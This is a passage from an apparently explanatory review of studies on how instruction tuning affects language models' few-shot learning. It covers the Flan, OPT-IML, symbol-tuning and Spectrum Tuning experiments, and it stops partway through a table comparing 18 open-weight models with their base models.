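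Chung and colleagues (2022) made Flan-PaLM by tuning Google's much larger PaLM models on 1,836 tasks, using prompts with and without examples. Tuning raised few-shot accuracy on two benchmarks, according to scores collected by Iyer and colleagues. Five-shot accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.1 to 59.6 for the 62B model and from 71.3 to 73.5 for the 540B model. Three-shot accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 37.4 to 47.5 and from 49.1 to 57.9, respectively. The collection has no zero-shot scores for these models, so it cannot show whether tuning reduced the gain from examples.

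### Changing the share of few-shot prompts

If learning to follow bare instructions inherently weakens learning from examples, then adding more training prompts of one kind should reduce the benefit of the other kind. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Flan Collection*. They used a 3B version of T5, a Google model in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer. They tuned it repeatedly on the data used to tune Flan-PaLM, varying the proportion of prompts that contained examples.

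Tuning on a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot prompts gave better zero-shot and few-shot performance than tuning on either kind alone. They had expected a trade-off, particularly in a model this small. Adding as little as 5% few-shot prompts to zero-shot tuning data clearly improved zero-shot performance, and adding 10% raised it by more than two points. Including 10% or more zero-shot prompts also improved few-shot performance. Scores peaked at various points between 10% and 90% few-shot prompts, both on tasks used in tuning and on held-out ones. Within that range, the exact share mattered much less than including both kinds.

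A separate experiment gives fuller numbers. Longpre and colleagues removed the few-shot templates from their final recipe and kept everything else:

| Test | Zero-shot, without → with few-shot templates | Few-shot, without → with | Example gain, without | Example gain, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks also used in tuning | 72.5 → 73.8 | 62.2 → 74.8 | −10.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 chain-of-thought tasks | 38.9 → 35.8 | 28.6 → 34.1 | −10.3 | −1.7 |
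| MMLU | 47.3 → 50.3 | 38.7 → 52.4 | −8.6 | 2.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 27.6 → 26.2 | 30.8 → 39.3 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought | 18.6 → 33.9 | 23.3 → 35.2 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

The few-shot templates raised every few-shot score, by between 5.5 and 13.7 points. Zero-shot scores rose on three tests and fell by 3.1 and 1.4 points on the other two, so the paper's claim that mixing prompts helps in all settings is slightly too strong. But these losses are smaller than the few-shot gains, and both zero-shot and few-shot scores rose on MMLU, the largest held-out test.

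The model tuned without few-shot templates largely fits the trade-off claim. It does well when given only an instruction, but adding examples to the prompt lowers its score by about ten points on three of the five tests. The same base model, tuned on the same tasks, gains from examples when the tuning data includes few-shot prompts. The loss therefore comes from the choice of training prompts, not from instruction tuning itself.

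Other collections produced the same weakness. When the team tuned the 3B model on the original FLAN data, adding examples to the prompt lowered its MMLU score from 41.4 to 34.8. With P3++, another collection aimed at zero-shot use, the score fell from 46.1 to 34.1.

Longpre and colleagues do not give scores for the untuned 3B model, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether tuning without few-shot prompts made the model worse. It probably did not lower the model's MMLU score. The 3B model tuned without few-shot prompts scored 38.7, while the larger untuned T5, at 11B, scored only 25.9 with five examples in figures collected by Iyer and colleagues, barely better than guessing among four options.

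T5 may also need demonstrations in its tuning data more than most current models do. Iyer and colleagues compared OPT-IML with T0, a tuned 11B T5, on the PromptSource tasks. Neither model had been tuned on demonstrations. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered T0's average from 53.8 to 47.8 and raised that of the 175B OPT-IML from 53.2 to 55.6. Iyer and colleagues suggest that models like OPT and GPT-3, which treat prompt and answer as one continuous text, adapt to few-shot prompts more easily. The difference in size could also contribute.

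InstructGPT's supervised data also mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Longpre and colleagues call this an underappreciated decision that OpenAI never examined. The mixture may explain why supervised tuning left most of the model's few-shot scores nearly intact. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what mixture text-davinci-002 was trained on.

### When demonstrations made a model worse

Iyer and colleagues ran a similar experiment on OPT 30B, and their result suggests the opposite. For each training item, they drew a random number of demonstrations, from zero to five, and separated them with three line breaks. They tested two shares of prompts with demonstrations and two training objectives. One objective trained the model to predict only the final answer. The other, which I call "extended" in the table because it covers more text, also trained the model to predict the demonstrations after the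 first question.

 The averages were:

| Training prompts with demonstrations | Objective | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Final answer | 44.7 | 56.0 |
| 7.5% | Final answer | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| 7.5% | Extended | 44.5 | 54.8 |
| 32.9% | Final answer | 43.8 | 53.8 |
| 32.9% | Extended | 45.2 | 55.0 |

Training with demonstrations lowered the five-shot average in all four cases, by 1.0 to 4.4 points, even though it was meant to raise it. The final OPT-IML models were therefore trained without them.

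Most of the decline was in a few categories. The five-shot score on word analogies fell from 55.9 to between 35.9 and 42.9, and the score on detecting stereotypes fell from 79.9 to below 70. With the final-answer objective, the reasoning score fell from 18.3 to about 5 or less, because the models gave short answers even when the examples in the prompt showed worked steps. In other categories, the demonstrations often helped. Five-shot scores on unfamiliar question-answering datasets rose in all four cases, by up to 6.9 points. Scores on MMLU, where the team compared the probabilities of fixed answers, rose in three of the four.

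Iyer and colleagues examined the faulty outputs and found that the models no longer strictly followed the pattern of the examples. Changing the separator at test time greatly reduced the problem, so the models had apparently overfit to the three line breaks used in training. The Flan Collection's templates, by contrast, varied the separators, the spacing and the position of the instruction. Longpre and colleagues thought this variety was important but ran no dedicated experiment on it. It could well explain why demonstrations helped their model and hurt OPT, though the two models also differ in design and size, and neither team tried the other's templates.

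A model can also become dependent on the number of demonstrations it was tuned with. Iyer and colleagues tested Tk-Instruct, an 11B model tuned on prompts with exactly two examples, on the Super-NaturalInstructions categories. It scored 46.1 with no examples, 65.3 with two and 58.4 with five. The score fell with five because the prompt looked less like the training data. So including demonstrations in the tuning data doesn't necessarily improve few-shot learning, and a fixed format may harm it.

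### MindLLM and the loss of imitation

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *MindLLM*, are among the few who assert that instruction tuning itself damages in-context learning. They trained two small Chinese and English models from scratch and tuned them on instructions. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to continue a text and hence to imitate earlier instances in it, while tuning shifts its attention to the relation between an instruction and its answer. This disrupts the imitation on which few-shot prompts depend. The idea resembles later work on format specialisation and is plausible enough. The evidence they offer for it is the following set of scores, on MMLU and two Chinese exam benchmarks:

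| Model and benchmark | Zero-shot, base → tuned | Few-shot, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, C-Eval | 25.7 → 26.4 | 26.0 → 27.2 |
| 1.3B, MMLU | 23.3 → 24.8 | 26.6 → 26.9 |
| 1.3B, CMMLU | 25.0 → 25.2 | 25.1 → 24.7 |
| 3B, C-Eval | 25.0 → 26.0 | 25.9 → 25.8 |
| 3B, MMLU | 24.7 → 24.6 | 26.0 → 24.7 |
| 3B, CMMLU | 24.8 → 25.4 | 24.9 → 25.2 |

The zero-shot score rises by 0.65 points on average, while the average few-shot score does not change. In two of the six pairs, the zero-shot score rises but the few-shot score falls, by 0.4 points in one pair and 0.1 in the other.

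All three benchmarks offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%, and every number in the table lies between 23.3 and 27.2. The models could hardly do these tasks before tuning, with or without examples, so they had little ability for tuning to reduce. The largest fall, 1.3 points on MMLU, is about two and a half standard errors on a test of some 14,000 questions, but a guessing model's score can change by that much if it favours a different letter. The base model's score is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues give the 3B model's zero-shot MMLU score as 24.7 in this comparison and 24.5 in another, and using the second figure would turn the change of −0.1 into +0.1.

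The choice of tuning data also biases the comparison toward zero-shot performance. Yang and colleagues grouped their instructions by how predictable the base model found them, then tuned a separate model on 50,000 items from each of five groups. The tuned C-Eval and MMLU scores above match those of the groups that did best, or tied for best, in the zero-shot test. Picking the highest of five zero-shot scores inflates the zero-shot gain, and the few-shot scores were not selected this way. Yang and colleagues also found that somewhat more predictable data was better for few-shot performance, so choosing a different group might have reversed the pattern.

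After tuning on the Flan Collection, the 3B T5 model scored 50.3 on MMLU without examples and 52.4 with them, and even OPT at 1.3B improved in both settings, so small size doesn't explain MindLLM's result. MindLLM is weak evidence about whether instruction tuning helps or harms in-context learning.

### Do the held-out tasks resemble the training tasks?

Even if accurate, these scores may not measure in-context learning. Collections of this size contain tasks similar to those in almost any standard test, so examples in the prompt may add little after tuning.

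There is good evidence that similarity between the tuning data and the test task matters. OPT-IML's tuning data included Spider, a dataset of database queries. Five examples raised the base 175B model's score on Spider from 34.0 to 50.5, while the tuned model scored 85.3 without examples and 84.0 with them. Such training can greatly improve even a tiny model. Yang and colleagues tuned a 1.3B model on four million Chinese exam questions, and its zero-shot score on C-Eval rose from 25.7 to 41.6. In the OPT 30B experiments, examples remained most useful on held-out tasks with unusual forms of answer, such as word analogies, where they raised the tuned model's score from 13.5 to 55.9.

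The teams took different precautions against overlap between training and test tasks. Wei and colleagues excluded entire clusters of tasks from training, though they acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters was partly subjective. Iyer and colleagues evaluated separately on tasks from new categories, new tasks from familiar categories, and new items from familiar tasks. They also searched for shared sequences of 13 words and manually examined about 14,000 pairs of training and test tasks that overlapped noticeably. This removes copied questions, but two datasets can test the same skill even if they have no sentences in common.

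The zero-shot gains come partly from learning to use instructions, not just from practising a range of tasks. When Wei and colleagues tuned FLAN on the same datasets with the instructions removed, or replaced by the name of the dataset, both versions did substantially worse on held-out clusters. Examples sometimes lower a tuned model's score, and an unfamiliar prompt format explains this better than a lack of room for improvement. On question-answering datasets that were new to OPT 30B but of a familiar type, the tuned model had plenty of room to improve on its score of 65.1 without examples, but it scored 58.0 with them. In the T5 experiments, adding few-shot prompts to the tuning data removed most such losses.

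The objection also weakens these results as evidence against the trade-off claim. If tuning teaches the task, it can raise the few-shot score too, even in a model that makes no use of the examples. The improvement in FLAN's classification scores, from 54.2 to 64.9 with examples, shows that a user loses nothing by choosing the tuned model, but not that the model learns from its prompt as well as LaMDA-PT did. Testing that requires examples with information that neither the instruction nor the training data could have supplied, such as arbitrary labels. Researchers later used such labels to tune Flan-PaLM further, in a method called symbol tuning. Of the tasks here, MultiWoZ comes closest to such a test because of its special notation, and it is also where tuning did the most harm.

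## Tests in which the answer must be learned from the examples

A few-shot score on an ordinary benchmark mixes two abilities, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, then does it with what it learned in training. In task learning, the model learns a connection between questions and answers from the examples that it would not have predicted without them. Researchers separate the two abilities by changing the labels in the examples.

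### One prompt with three sets of labels

Take the film-review prompt again, without the instruction. The first two reviews are solved examples, and the model has to label the third.

| Review | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would happily watch it again tomorrow. | positive | negative | foo |
| Two hours of my life that I will not get back. | negative | positive | bar |
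| The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. | negative | positive | bar |

The last row gives the answer that fits the examples. With ordinary labels, either ability is enough to find it. With arbitrary labels, a model that only recognises the task can classify the third review as unfavourable, but has no basis for choosing between "foo" and "bar". With flipped labels, recognition leads to the wrong answer, and the model must follow the two examples instead of what it has already learned about the word "negative".

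The same model can give different results on the two altered prompts. It might learn from the examples what "foo" stands for, yet still call a bad review "negative" when the examples label bad reviews "positive". Such a model can learn from its prompt, but it follows its prior expectations when the examples conflict with them.

Neither test requires much learning. A model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to learn which of the two labels stands for praise.

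### Base models and flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) ran both tests on five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The seven classification datasets included film-review sentiment, hate speech, duplicate questions and RTE, which tests whether a passage supports a conclusion. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class, and each model answered 100 questions per dataset.

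The flipped-label test excluded the one dataset with more than two classes. It reversed a growing share of the labels in the examples, from none to all, but scored the model against the original labels. When all the labels are reversed, low accuracy therefore means that the model followed its examples. A model that scores 80% with ordinary labels will score 20% if it reverses all its answers and will stay at 80% if it ignores the examples.

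Small models' scores hardly changed as the share of flipped labels rose, and often stayed above 50% even when every label was wrong. The largest GPT-3 model's score fell only to about the level of guessing. It had stopped relying on the meaning of the labels but had not adopted the reversed rule. Larger models in other families scored well below 50%, so Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior expectations appears with scale.

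The most striking result comes from a tuned model, text-davinci-002, whose accuracy fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. Reversing every answer would have taken it to 9.7%, so the drop was about 84% of what full reversal would produce. Fu, Peng and Khot described this model as having partly lost its in-context learning to supervised tuning. It may still have lost some, since the paper gives code-davinci-002's curve only as a plot, without exact figures to compare. But it clearly kept a good deal, because 32 examples were enough to largely override the ordinary meaning of "positive".

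Scale had a similar effect when the labels were arbitrary. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with words such as "foo" and "bar" reduced the accuracy of small models much more than that of large ones. On RTE, the 8B and 62B versions of PaLM did no better than guessing, while the 540B version did well. A purer test of learning used lists of 16 numbers, labelled according to a linear rule that the prompt did not state. The models had no familiar task to recognise, so they had to find the rule in the examples. Even the largest Codex model found only part of it, beating guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones beat guessing by at most 9.

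Flipped labels usually lower performance, even in models that can handle them. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compares ordinary and flipped labels in several models, including LLaMA and Falcon, with as many examples as the set-up allowed. Averaged over 100 runs, performance was usually significantly worse with flipped labels. A tuned model's poor result on this test is therefore evidence about the effect of tuning only if its base model did better.

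### PaLM before and after instruction tuning

PaLM and Flan-PaLM allow that comparison because they differ only by instruction tuning. Jerry Wei and colleagues declined to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 in the same way because they could not tell whether tuning was the only difference.

When all the labels in the examples were flipped, the accuracy of the PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored below random guessing. The standard error of a score on 600 questions is about two percentage points, so sampling noise cannot explain the gap. Instruction tuning had made the models less likely to follow examples that contradicted what they had already learned.

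With arbitrary labels, Flan-PaLM instead did better than PaLM, most clearly at 8B, where the tuned model led by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62B base model. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the capacity to learn new labels, but strengthens the use of prior knowledge more.

The evidence that tuning made Flan-PaLM more reluctant to follow flipped labels is stronger than the evidence that it helped the model learn arbitrary ones. The tuning had covered sentiment and inference tasks much like those in the test. This could have strengthened the model's expectations about these datasets. It could also have helped with arbitrary labels, because a model that has practised telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones has less left to learn from the prompt. A later experiment used eleven datasets that were not part of the tuning, and Flan-PaLM was still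 reluctant to follow flipped labels at every model size. But with arbitrary labels and four examples per class, Flan-PaLM 8B scored 42.4% when the prompt included an instruction and 44.2% when it did not, while guessing would have given 42.4%, so any ability the small model had gained to learn arbitrary labels was of little use on unfamiliar data with fewer examples.

The reluctance is a fault when the user chose the labels deliberately, for example because their company uses an ordinary word in an unusual sense. But a user who has mislabelled a few reviews would want the model to ignore the errors.

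### Symbol tuning

That later experiment tested a remedy. Instruction tuning never forces a model to use its examples, because the instruction and the meaningful labels already define the task. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed both. They took these steps:

1. They collected 22 public classification datasets and left out the instructions.
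2. In each training prompt, they replaced the labels with symbols drawn at random from about 30,000 integers, combinations of characters, and words. They kept a further 270,000 or so for testing.
3. They put between 2 and 10 examples per class into each prompt and varied its layout.
4. They tuned Flan-PaLM on these prompts, for 4,000 steps at 8B and 62B and 1,000 steps at 540B. The original instruction tuning had taken at least 40,000 and 21,000 steps.
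5. They tested the models on the eleven unused datasets, with four examples per class and at most 100 questions each.

The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. The second 62B model had more pretraining than the first. For the flipped-label column, the team reversed the labels in both the examples and the answer key, so a high score there means the model followed its examples.

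| Model | Ordinary labels, with instruction | Ordinary labels, no instruction | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 | 26.5 → 53.0 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 23.8 → 57.5 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 | 27.3 → 62.3 |
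| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 | 20.7 → 54.7 |
| Guessing | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 50 |

With arbitrary labels, every model improved by 5.5 to 15.8 points. With ordinary labels, the three larger models improved slightly, mostly within sampling error, and the 8B model lost six or seven points. The gains came from the kind of data, not from the extra training. When Wei and colleagues continued ordinary instruction tuning for the same number of steps, accuracy on flipped labels changed by at most 1.5 points.

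Symbol tuning raised the flipped-label scores by 26.5 to 35 points, to a level that Wei and colleagues describe as similar to or better than that of the original PaLM models. It therefore reversed at least part of the loss from instruction tuning. But the average was a little above 50%, and a model that treated the labels as meaningless and guessed would score 50%, so the average does not show that the models had learned the reversed rule. The symbol-tuned models did much better than guessing on some datasets, including one that separates subjective from objective sentences, but Wei and colleagues report that they did not do significantly better on average.

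The kind of symbol also mattered. After tuning with integers alone, the 8B model scored 66.9% and 65.5% with ordinary labels, which was no loss, and about 54% with arbitrary ones. Its score on flipped labels rose only to 33.3%, and training on combinations of characters raised it to no more than 34.3%. Training on words was the most effective way to get models to follow flipped labels, presumably because only words have a meaning to disregard. At 8B, it also seems to have reduced performance with ordinary labels, apparently because a small model learns to disregard all labels, including helpful ones.

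Some of the improvement carried over to tasks without labels. In one set, the model is given four pairs of number lists and has to infer the operation, such as removing the last element. Average accuracy rose by 18.2 points at 8B, by 11.1 and 15.5 for the two 62B models, and by 3.6 at 540B. On tests with binary strings, where the rule might be to swap zeros and ones, the gains ranged from 4.7 to 15.3 points. The tuning data contained no numerical or algorithmic tasks, so the models had become better at looking for a rule in the examples, not just at matching texts to arbitrary labels.

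The zero-shot results matter most for the trade-off claim. Wei and colleagues found that symbol tuning lowered zero-shot scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions, by at most 1.7 points, even though all the training prompts contained examples to give the symbols meaning. A drop of that size is within the noise of this kind of training. When they continued instruction tuning on the 8B model instead, its five-shot MMLU score fell from 49.5 to 47.2 after 1,000 steps and rose to 49.0 after another 1,000. Symbol tuning changed the larger models' five-shot MMLU and three-shot BIG-Bench Hard scores by no more than about one point.

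So a small amount of further training, relative to the original, largely reversed the weakness that instruction tuning had caused in PaLM, with no clear loss of zero-shot performance in models above 8B. The zero-shot evidence is narrow, however, because MMLU questions offer four fixed answers, and a model could keep its score there while getting worse at following open-ended requests. Flan-PaLM was also not a chat model and had not been through reinforcement learning.

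### Steering a model with examples

Models in use now have usually been through several further stages of training. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) compared base models with their developers' tuned versions in three open-weight families of this kind: Google's Gemma 3 at 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 at 14B and Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8B.

They distinguish the two uses of examples slightly differently. In capability elicitation, the examples bring out knowledge or skills the model already has. In-context steerability is the model's ability to update its predictions using new information in the prompt, which need not contradict anything it already knows. For example, if a user supplies five emails so that the model can write a sixth in the same style, no instruction or general knowledge could replace them. A good model should start by considering all the many possible styles and narrow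 them down as it reads.

To measure this, Sorensen and colleagues assembled Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many concern a single person, such as a task built from the World Values Survey in which the model sees up to 21 of one respondent's answers and has to predict the next. In others, the model has to produce the next draw from an unknown probability distribution, or another item in a series of interchangeable texts such as haikus. As a control, the team put eight ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and DROP, into the same format.

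The prompt format could easily have skewed the comparison. The base models received a plain-text prompt with the words "Description", "Input" and "Output". The team tried that prompt and two chat-style versions on each tuned model, and kept whichever worked best. Llama did best with the plain-text prompt, while Gemma and Qwen did best with a chat template that explained the task in detail. The tuned models therefore had some advantage in the choice of prompt.

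Each comparison covers one model family on one task. On the tasks that require steering, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 comparisons, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. (The paper gives the total as 76, but these counts add up to 75.) Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train chat models on. On the control benchmarks, tuning raised accuracy in 8 comparisons, made no significant difference in 13 and lowered it in 2.

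This is the broadest evidence that tuning makes models worse at using new information in the examples but not at recognizing tasks they already know. It doesn't show which stage of tuning is responsible, because the released models had gone through supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Sorensen and colleagues leave a comparison of the stages to future work. The Flan-PaLM results suggest that supervised tuning alone can cause the harm, at least for flipped labels.

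### Accuracy and confidence

The counts leave out the size of the losses, but Sorensen and colleagues give full scores for the five multiple-choice tasks they held back to test their own training method. The tasks cover the World Values Survey, British residents' opinions, chatbot preferences, simulated preferences among flights, and a "number game" in which people judge whether a number belongs to the same set as some others. Across the 15 pairs of scores (five tasks in each of three model families), the base models average 42.6% and the tuned ones 42.7%. Accuracy fell in nine pairs and rose in six. In the number game, where the answers depend most on guessing a rule, the tuned version was more accurate in all three families, by 1.2 to 5 percentage points.

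The damage on these five tasks shows up in a different measure, the loss. For the kth answer in a prompt, this is

loss = −log p(y_k | description, earlier examples)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. Accuracy depends only on the option that the model ranks first. The loss also depends on how much probability is left for the others. The table compares both on the World Values Survey. The last column is the calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model was and how often it was right.

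| Base → tuned | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1 → 40.4 | 1.50 → 4.10 | 0.015 → 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 1.74 → 4.35 | 0.020 → 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 → 39.4 | 1.57 → 1.76 | 0.012 → 0.024 |

A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the respondent's real answer, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2%. Tuned Gemma picked the right answer almost as often as its base model, but when it was wrong, it gave the right answer almost no probability. Across the multiple-choice tasks, Gemma and Qwen had a higher loss after tuning in all 50 comparisons. Llama's loss was higher in 11, about the same in 11 and lower in 3. On tasks with written answers, the loss was higher in 117 of 144 comparisons and lower in two.

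Llama's tuned version was also better calibrated than its base model on four of the five tasks in the printed results, while Gemma and Qwen got worse on all five. Llama was the only tuned model that received the plain-text prompt, so chat templates may have contributed to the overconfidence. But the team chose the templates because Gemma and Qwen performed best with them, so a plain prompt would probably not have helped those two. Developers also tune their models differently, and some methods evidently do much less harm than others.

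For someone who wants a single best guess about a respondent, the loss on this task is at most a point or two of accuracy, but it is large for anyone who needs to know how certain that guess is or to simulate a varied population.

Low accuracy on these tasks need not come from tuning. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a written rule, then showed a second model only the labelled texts. The second model had to write a rule that would produce those labels, and the team checked whether that rule gave the same labels as the original on new texts. They tried about 1,200 concepts. The second model was good at recovering rules about local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Rules tied to identity and social groups, such as a comedian's voice, seemed likely to remain unrecoverable even for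 much more capable models, and examples helped little. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts the models struggled to recover. A model that fails to capture a particular person's outlook from a handful of answers may therefore have a limitation that its base model shares.

### Is it a trade-off?

Sorensen and colleagues average their steerability scores over prompts with one or more examples, so there is no zero-shot score to compare them with. A tuned model that gave extreme probabilities from the start would have a high loss however many examples it saw, even if it learned as much from each one as its base model did. The result therefore shows that tuned models predict worse than their base models after reading the examples, but not that they learn less from the examples.

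In a further experiment, the team gave the models no examples. They described a situation, asked a question about it, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers with a known distribution, such as the survey responses of a country's population. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Gemma, the divergence on national survey answers rose from 0.094 before tuning to 0.270 after. The tuned models did worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the task of drawing balls from an urn, contrary to the paper's claim that tuning worsened results on all of the tasks.

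On tasks with many acceptable answers, tuning also harms the predictions a model makes from a description alone, so zero-shot and few-shot performance both seem to fall.

But a test of variety in the same paper does show a strict trade-off. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 requests that have several correct answers, such as naming a US state, a chemical element or a prime number below 100. They sampled 100 answers per request and counted the ones that were both correct and different from each other. The averages over the three families were:

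| Distinct correct answers out of 100 | Description only | Description and three examples | Example gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 5.8 | 44.2 | 38.4 |
| Tuned models | 11.7 | 20.7 | 9.0 |

Tuning doubled the zero-shot count and more than halved the few-shot count, which fits the definition exactly. It is also the largest such effect so far that did not come from a single small dataset. But the zero-shot rise was uneven across models. Tuned Llama produced about 24 distinct answers, while tuned Gemma and Qwen produced only five or six, no more than the base models' average.

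Tuning raised the share of correct answers both with and without examples. Without examples, over 70% of the tuned models' answers were valid, compared with under 20% for the base models. The few-shot count fell because the tuned models repeated the same correct answers, not because they failed to infer the task from the examples. The repetition continued even when the prompt gave three examples with different states or elements. The base models could produce many correct answers but needed the examples to identify the task.

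Human evaluation gave a similar result for open-ended requests, though it covered only the Gemma models. For two sets of 100 prompts, judges marked which of a model's four answers to each prompt were acceptable. The base model, with four sample exchanges in its prompt, gave fewer acceptable answers than the tuned model, but its answers varied so much more that it gave a larger number of distinct, acceptable ones.

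### Spectrum Tuning as a remedy

Sorensen and colleagues also propose a way of training that avoids the loss. Like symbol tuning, it fills the training prompts with examples that the model cannot do without, but the examples come from tasks with a range of valid answers. The procedure, which they call Spectrum Tuning, is short:

1. Start from a base model and pick a task, such as one person's survey answers.
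2. Put its description first, then the task's inputs and outputs in random order. Leave out the description in 20% of cases.
3. Train the model to predict each output, but not the description or the inputs. If there is no description, skip the first output as well.
4. Go through the data once, about 38,800 sequences in all.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the outputs that would fit it. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting to the examples it has seen. Ordinary instruction tuning typically gives the model one request and one good answer, so it doesn't reward either behavior.

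On held-out tasks, the resulting models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was higher in three, lower in two and not significantly different in ten. They gave 36.7 distinct correct answers without examples and 49.2 with three examples, more than either the base or the tuned models. They gained less from examples than the base models did, but only because they already gave more correct answers without them.

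The team trained base models in the same format on tasks with a single right answer, using a tenth as many sequences. Given three examples and no description, these models gave 21.2 distinct answers, compared with 35.5 for models trained on an equally small sample of the Spectrum data and 37.2 for base models without further training. Supervised training on single-answer tasks was enough to make the models' answers less varied, without any reinforcement learning.

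Yet Spectrum Tuning isn't a replacement for ordinary post-training. On IFEval, a test of compliance with explicit instructions, the Spectrum version of Gemma scored 0.41, about the same as the base model's 0.44 and half of the 0.81 that Google's tuned version achieved. Llama's pattern was similar. The method improves on the base model at tasks with many answers and leaves it roughly where it was as an assistant. (Qwen's base model already scored 0.73 on IFEval, so it may have met a good deal of instruction data in pretraining, which would make it a less clean starting point than the other two.)

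In one variation, the team ran the same training on the developers' tuned models instead of the base models, which gives more evidence about whether the damage is permanent. The table shows the losses relative to standard Spectrum Tuning (set to 1) and the number of distinct correct answers produced from a description and three examples.

| Model | Loss, multiple choice | Loss, written answers | Distinct correct answers |
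|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 1.00 | 44.2 |
| Tuned by the developer | 2.62 | 1.30 | 20.7 |
| Tuned by the developer, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.05 | 45.2 |

The additional training removed nearly all of the damage. With the default settings, one pass through the data updates the weights only about 19 times. So few updates seem unlikely to rebuild an ability that earlier training had erased, so the tuned models had probably kept the ability but stopped using it. Symbol tuning suggests the same about Flan-PaLM. Neither result establishes whether one model can both learn from examples this way and follow instructions well as a chat assistant. Symbol tuning started with a model that was not a chat assistant, and the Spectrum scores for retrained chat models cover only tasks with many valid answers, not how well those models still follow instructions.

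## Eighteen open-weight models compared with their base models

People mostly use few-shot prompts for ordinary work, such as classifying headlines or pulling figures out of a report. In *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) compared 18 open-weight models with their base models on such tasks. The models came from Meta, Mistral AI, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and the smallest had one billion parameters. The researchers also averaged each pair's weights in different proportions to see whether a model with weaker tuning would do better.

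Developers rarely release intermediate post-training checkpoints, so the team could only compare each base model with its final post-trained version. The results therefore can't separate the effects of supervised tuning and RLHF.

### The tests

The benchmark has 21 datasets, many of which appeared in the earlier experiments, including MMLU, HellaSwag, DROP, QuAC and BIG-Bench Hard. Seven come from finance and involve tasks such as judging the sentiment of a statement or answering questions about a table. In two others, the prompt includes passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

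The few-shot prompts contained only one solved example for twelve of the datasets, two to five for eight, and 20 for one. The team drew the examples at random for each question and scored the answers by the probabilities of the full answers, by the probabilities of the letters next to the listed options, or by comparing the model's written answer with the correct one.

When İrsoy and colleagues scored a dataset in more than one way, they kept the highest result, so a model did not lose points just because one format suited it badly. But 11 of the 21 datasets use only written answers, mostly scored by F1, which penalises extra words. The researchers name wordiness as a likely reason tuned models do badly on such tasks.

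The few-shot prompts shown in the paper are plain text, typically a question followed by "Answer:". The paper doesn't state whether the team put them inside the tuned models' chat templates. If not, the unfamiliar format may account for some of the losses. The effect may not be large, since Llama 3.1 8B did best with a plain prompt in Sorensen and colleagues' experiments.

### Scores before and after tuning

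The table's first three numeric columns give the base model's average few-shot score, the tuned model's, and the difference. The last three describe the best mixture of the two models, which is explained below.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | Best mixture | Tuning strength | Win rate, mixture minus tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.9 | 50.5 | −1.4 | 52.8 | 5/8 | −4.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | −3.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
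| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | −1.1 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | −1.9 | 70.4 | 3/8 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | +1.9 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | +0.8 | 71.3 | 4/8 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 45.4 | +2.2 | 45.9 | 5/8 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 | 55.6 | +2.0 | 57.2 | 5/8 | −8.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | +1.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
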